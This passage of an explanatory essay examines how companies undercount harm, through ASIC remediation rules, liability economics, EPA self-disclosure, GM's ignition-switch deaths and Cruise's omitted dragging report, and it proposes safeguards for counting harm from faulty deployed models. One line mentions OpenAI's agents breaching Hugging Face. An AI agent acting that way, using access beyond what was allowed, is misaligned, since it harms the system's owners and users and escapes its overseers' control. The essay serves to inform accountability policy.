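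ASIC doesn't expect firms to overpay every customer, and it allows them to take the savings from simpler methods into account. Suppose checking a file costs A$100 and the firm overcharged 60% of its customers. If c is the cost of a check, s the share overcharged and L the fee, refunding everyone costs L per customer and checking first costs c + sL. Refunding everyone is therefore cheaper when

L < c / (1 − s)

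which here is A$250. Another of ASIC's examples is a firm that automatically refunds all fees below a set amount and checks the files of customers who paid more.

The guide is stricter about paying everyone the average loss, which gives too little to those who lost most. ASIC accepts this only in limited circumstances, such as when losses vary little. ASIC also rejects the assumption that clients who have not complained are satisfied. Its companion guide, *Making it right* (2022), advises firms to avoid asking customers for information and to give them the benefit of the doubt.

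Firms have not always followed this advice. Money Management's *ASIC review identifies licensees remediation problems* reports that some firms' policies required unnecessary approvals before a review could go back more than a certain number of years. Firms also did not always consider assumptions that would favour customers. A review period that is too short can exclude harmed people before anyone looks at their files.

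## Who gains from a low count, and what limits undercounting?

A short review period saves a company money, and it is one of several choices that can lower the count of people harmed without anyone saying anything false. Suppose a faulty billing model overcharged 10,000 people, and the company makes four choices, each of which it could defend on its own.

| Choice | Possible defence | Share kept | People left |
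|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the later part of the fault period | Earlier logs are incomplete | 70% | 7,000 |
| Ignore losses under $50 | Small refunds cost more to process than they are worth | 50% | 3,500 |
| Count only people the company can contact | It can't pay someone it can't find | 60% | 2,100 |
| Require proof that the fault caused the loss | Bills can be wrong for other reasons | 50% | 1,050 |

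The company reports 1,050 people, about a tenth of those it overcharged, although no single choice removed more than half of the people still in the count. If each choice had removed only half as large a share, the count would still have fallen to 3,825. The last two choices don't belong in a count of harm, because whether a customer has moved house or kept her old bills affects whether the company can pay her, but not whether she lost money.

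Public databases miss incidents in much the same way. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the biases that affect whether a harm is recorded in a database "compound multiplicatively", and that one of them arises because some people have a reason to keep quiet.

### The incentive not to look

A company can save even more by never starting a count. If liability equals the harm, the company's expected payment is the harm in dollars multiplied by the probability that someone discovers it and makes the company pay. For a $10 million harm and a 25% probability, the expected payment is $2.5 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore not spend $4 million on checks, even if they would prevent the whole loss.

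Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The right amount follows from setting the expected payment equal to the harm. If D is what the company pays when someone catches it, then

q × D = H, so D = H / q

The multiplier is therefore 1/q. In the example it is 4, and the company pays $40 million: $10 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages. Its expected payment is $10 million, so spending $4 million on checks is now worthwhile.

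The multiplier corrects for undiscovered faults but not for uncounted victims. If the court relies on a count that captures only a fifth of the harm, multiplying by 4 gives $8 million, and the expected payment falls to $2 million. To correct for both, the multiplier would have to be 1/(q × r), where r is the share of the harm counted, which is 20 here. But a court that knew r could correct the count itself instead.

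The formula also treats q as fixed, but a company makes discovery more likely when it investigates its own fault. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that firms fear this because an investigation may prompt a disgruntled employee to blow the whistle and creates documents that opponents in a later lawsuit can demand. The table assumes that investigating raises the chance of discovery from 25% to 75%.

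| What the company pays if caught | Expected payment without investigating | Expected payment after investigating |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, the harm itself | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $40 million, the harm times four | $10 million | $30 million |
| $60 million if it did not investigate, $13.3 million if it did | $15 million | $10 million |

Looking for harm costs the company an extra $5 million under plain liability and an extra $20 million with the multiplier. A heavier penalty can therefore make a company more careful to prevent harm but less willing to look for it afterwards.

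The last row follows Arlen and Kraakman's proposal in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They favour high penalties, reduced for firms that monitor themselves, investigate and report. A firm that does all three still pays the harm divided by its probability of detection, here $10 million / 0.75. They keep this penalty because a firm that could escape payment by behaving reasonably would take on too much harmful business. Their article is about crimes and intentional wrongs by employees, but they say the basic structure also suits unintentional harms for which a firm is liable regardless of fault.

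Fear of creating evidence already seems to affect what companies learn from computer security failures. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and policyholders who want to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and companies bury forensic findings that might prove negligence. The paper cites evidence from cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

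### What companies disclose when fines are lower

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The company may still have to pay back what it gained from the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused or may cause serious harm.

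Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of those the EPA found. The disclosed violations also seemed less serious, judging by the fines before any discount.

Some of the difference may have causes other than companies admitting paperwork violations and hiding pollution. The policy itself excludes serious harm, and a few companies may dominate the total. The telecommunications firm GTE disclosed 600 violations, mostly failures to tell authorities about batteries containing acid, and ten other telecommunications companies disclosed 1,300 more. If all of these are in the data, eleven companies account for more than half of the violations. Either way, a large number of disclosures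 is poor evidence that companies are disclosing the violations that matter.

A more favourable study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better. Regulators also moved enforcement resources away from these firms. Better-run firms may be more willing to disclose, so the study is weaker evidence that a discount would improve a badly run firm.

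Even mandatory reports can arrive late. US medical device makers have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 1,004 death reports late, and three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports. The researchers could not determine the reason, so the delays don't prove concealment, but the regulator's count was too low until the late reports arrived.

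### General Motors: from 13 deaths to 124

A faulty ignition switch allows an unusually clear comparison between a company's own count of deaths and an outsider's. In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled 2.6 million cars because the switch could slip out of the "on" position, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. GM linked 13 deaths to the switch, a figure that CNNMoney (2014) described as an internal estimate that no outside investigator had verified. In a statement published with NBC Washington's *Reuters Report*, GM said that it had applied engineering criteria to the claims data it had, and that it had no information on most of the fatal crashes in the government's database.

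GM counted only people in the front seats whose airbags had failed to inflate. In 2006, two teenagers died after their Chevrolet Cobalt hit a tree in Wisconsin. CNNMoney (2014) reported that GM's list included Amy Rademaker, who was in the front, but not Natasha Weigel, who was in the back, where there were no airbags. Natasha's stepfather argued that both would be alive if the ignition switch had not failed. He was comparing the crash with a journey in a car whose switch worked, while GM took the crash as given and considered only whether an airbag might have saved the victim. His baseline is better for counting the deaths the switch caused, although someone would still have to establish that the switch caused this crash.

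GM then hired the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to run a compensation fund. Within about six weeks of opening, the fund had accepted 19 death claims. It eventually accepted 124 of 473, according to the final report that Autoblog (2015) reprinted. Feinberg's deputy, Camille Biros, told Fortune (2014) that GM had relied solely on engineering and that the fund's review was "more liberal".

The fund did not do engineering analyses to establish whether the switch had failed in a particular accident, but it did require evidence of causation. Feinberg (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that the defect had to be the "proximate cause" of the death or injury, and that claimants could support this with black-box data, police reports, photographs or witness statements. The fund rejected any claim where an airbag had inflated, because that showed the car still had power.

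The looser standard of proof probably explains much of the gap of 111 deaths, but the fund also covered a wider group, since it accepted claims for back-seat passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. It had more evidence too, because GM sent out over five million notices and families came forward with their own documents. The final report doesn't break down the 124 deaths by seat or by type of evidence, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

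Driver error can't explain the whole gap. The fund ignored it, although the files on 92 of the 124 deaths contained clear evidence of it, such as speeding, drink-driving or an unfastened seat belt. Excluding those 92 deaths would leave 32, still more than twice GM's figure. It would also be a mistake, because a working airbag might have saved a driver who was speeding.

The true number of deaths could be above or below 124. Without engineering evidence, the fund may have accepted some deaths that the switch did not cause. It also couldn't count deaths whose families never filed a claim, and it may have turned away families who lacked documents. GM agreed to adopt the fund's total as its official death toll and did not cap payments. But a generous count helped the company, because anyone who accepted an offer gave up the right to sue, and all 124 families accepted.

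### Cruise: one victim and a missing 20 feet

A report can list every victim and still understate what the model did. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

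The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video that day, but omitted the dragging from the written report it submitted that afternoon and from a second report on October 11. It first described the dragging in a report on November 3, according to its consent order with NHTSA.

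One person was injured in every version, but a reader of the first two reports would have blamed the injuries mainly on the human driver, who caused the first collision and perhaps made the second unavoidable. The car's software caused the dragging. A driver who knew the victim was under the car would not have dragged her.

Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that California's utilities commission fined it another $112,500 over the alleged cover-up. The penalties came to about $2.1 million, and the commercial damage was probably much greater. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had lost its licence to run driverless cars in California and laid off about a quarter of its staff, though the crash itself partly caused these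 losses.

After the crash, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The Justice Department gave it credit for cooperating and for publishing the findings of its internal investigation. That credit resembles the discount that Arlen and Kraakman recommend, except that Cruise offered to cooperate only after it learned of the government's investigation.

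### Recent AI incidents

Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns whether AI companies report incidents at all, not how they count victims. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports an incident or investigates it independently. Its main example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The voluntary investigations that followed produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered.

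This means outsiders have to rely largely on what the companies involved choose to examine and publish, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI understated anything.

### Who gains from a high count

Claimants can gain from a high count too. Filing a claim with GM's fund committed them to nothing, since they could see the offer before deciding whether to give up their right to sue. The fund rejected 91% of the 4,343 claims it received. Many of the rejected claimants may have believed the switch was to blame, but the number of claims would have been a very poor estimate of the number of people harmed.

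Campaigners gain attention from large numbers. In March 2014 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, publicised a figure of 303 deaths in two of the recalled models over about ten years, all in crashes where the airbags did not inflate. GM objected that the figure overstated the connection with the recall (GM Authority, 2014). GM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection was valid. Airbags are designed not to inflate in some crashes, and the 303 included deaths that would have happened even if the switch had worked perfectly.

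Reuters did better by including a comparison with other cars. *More deaths linked to GM ignition switch problem* (Geier, 2014) reports that Reuters found at least 74 more deaths in crashes similar to those on GM's list. Just Auto gives the rates of such crashes per 100,000 cars sold as 5.9 for the Saturn Ion, 4.1 for the Chevrolet Cobalt, 2.9 for the Ford Focus, 1.6 for the Honda Civic and about 1.0 for the Toyota Corolla. With the Focus as the baseline, the attributable fraction is 51% for the Ion and 29% for the Cobalt. With the Corolla, it is 83% and 76%. If these fractions also apply to the 74 deaths, between about 21 and 61 of them are excess deaths, depending on the baseline and on how many occurred in each model. Buyers of these cars may also have driven differently.

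Officials may prefer a high figure because they fear seeming complacent. That fear could have influenced England's first estimate of missed breast screenings, though the main cause of the high figure was a mistaken document. But high counts frighten people whom the fault did not harm, and they can spread a fixed compensation fund too thinly.

Still, an undercount is usually harder to correct, because the organisation that gains from it also holds the data. GM could respond to the figure of 303 by publishing its evidence, but a campaigner who suspects that a count of 1,050 should be 10,000 can't inspect the company's logs.

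### Safeguards

Using an outside counter made a large difference in GM's case. GM could not appeal Feinberg's decisions, and the fund's total was more than nine times GM's first figure. But GM decided which car models were eligible, and Feinberg could not add others. An estimator who decides each case but not the scope of the review can still produce a low count. For a faulty deployed model, the outsider should also be free to question the dates of the fault and the list of products that used the code.

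Fixing the analysis plan in advance prevents a company from choosing its method by its result. In the billing example, four yes-or-no choices give 16 possible counts, from 1,050 to 10,000. A company that has seen all 16 can pick the one it likes and justify it afterwards. A plan is less useful against a company that knows before running the analysis that every strict choice lowers the count. A regulator or representatives of the people affected should therefore see the plan before the analysis starts. The plan also has to allow for discoveries such as the second error that led Wells Fargo to raise its count. After such a discovery, the company can publish the results of both the original plan and the revised one.

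An outsider can't check a count without the old inputs and the old version of the model. But keeping them raises the chance that someone discovers a fault, so a company that expects to be at fault has a reason to delete them early. This is a good argument for a legal minimum retention period, and for a duty to preserve everything relevant as soon as anyone finds a fault. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report material software updates every 90 days for two years, and the miles its cars had driven in each postal area. Such reports would help an analyst establish when a fault began and how many miles it affected. The main drawback of long retention is the risk to privacy, because the logs may contain details of people's finances, illnesses or conversations.

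Publishing a range makes it harder to present a low figure as certain, but a range can mislead if it mixes different kinds of uncertainty. In the billing example, "between 1,050 and 10,000" looks like a margin of error, but the company knows it overcharged 10,000 people, and the lower figure comes from leaving some of them out. A report would be more informative if it gave the count after each choice, as in the first table, with a separate margin for chance at each step. Readers who disagree with the $50 threshold could then see how much it changes the count.

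Protecting companies that disclose harm early reduces the penalty they risk by looking for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better when combined with safe harbours, which are promises of lenient treatment, or other incentives to report. The protection should reduce fines but not compensation, so that victims don't receive less because the company came forward. Copying the EPA's exclusion of serious harm would remove the incentive in the cases where an early count is most valuable. A regulator could instead withdraw the reduction if a later audit finds far more victims than the company's published range allowed, so that a company couldn't qualify by promptly disclosing only a tenth of the harm.

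Presumptions against whoever lost the records, like those in Australia's guide for financial firms, also remove a reason to delete logs. If the billing company had to treat every customer as overcharged unless it could show otherwise, deleting the logs would cost it money.

A presumed number can be used to decide who pays, but it should not be quoted as an estimate. The BMJ Group announced that medical device manufacturers failed to submit over 1.2 million reports by the deadline. Based on their dates, 600,497 reports were late. The larger figure apparently adds 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates. A regulator could reasonably hold those against the manufacturers, but many may have arrived on time, and counting them all as late more than doubles the number known to be late.
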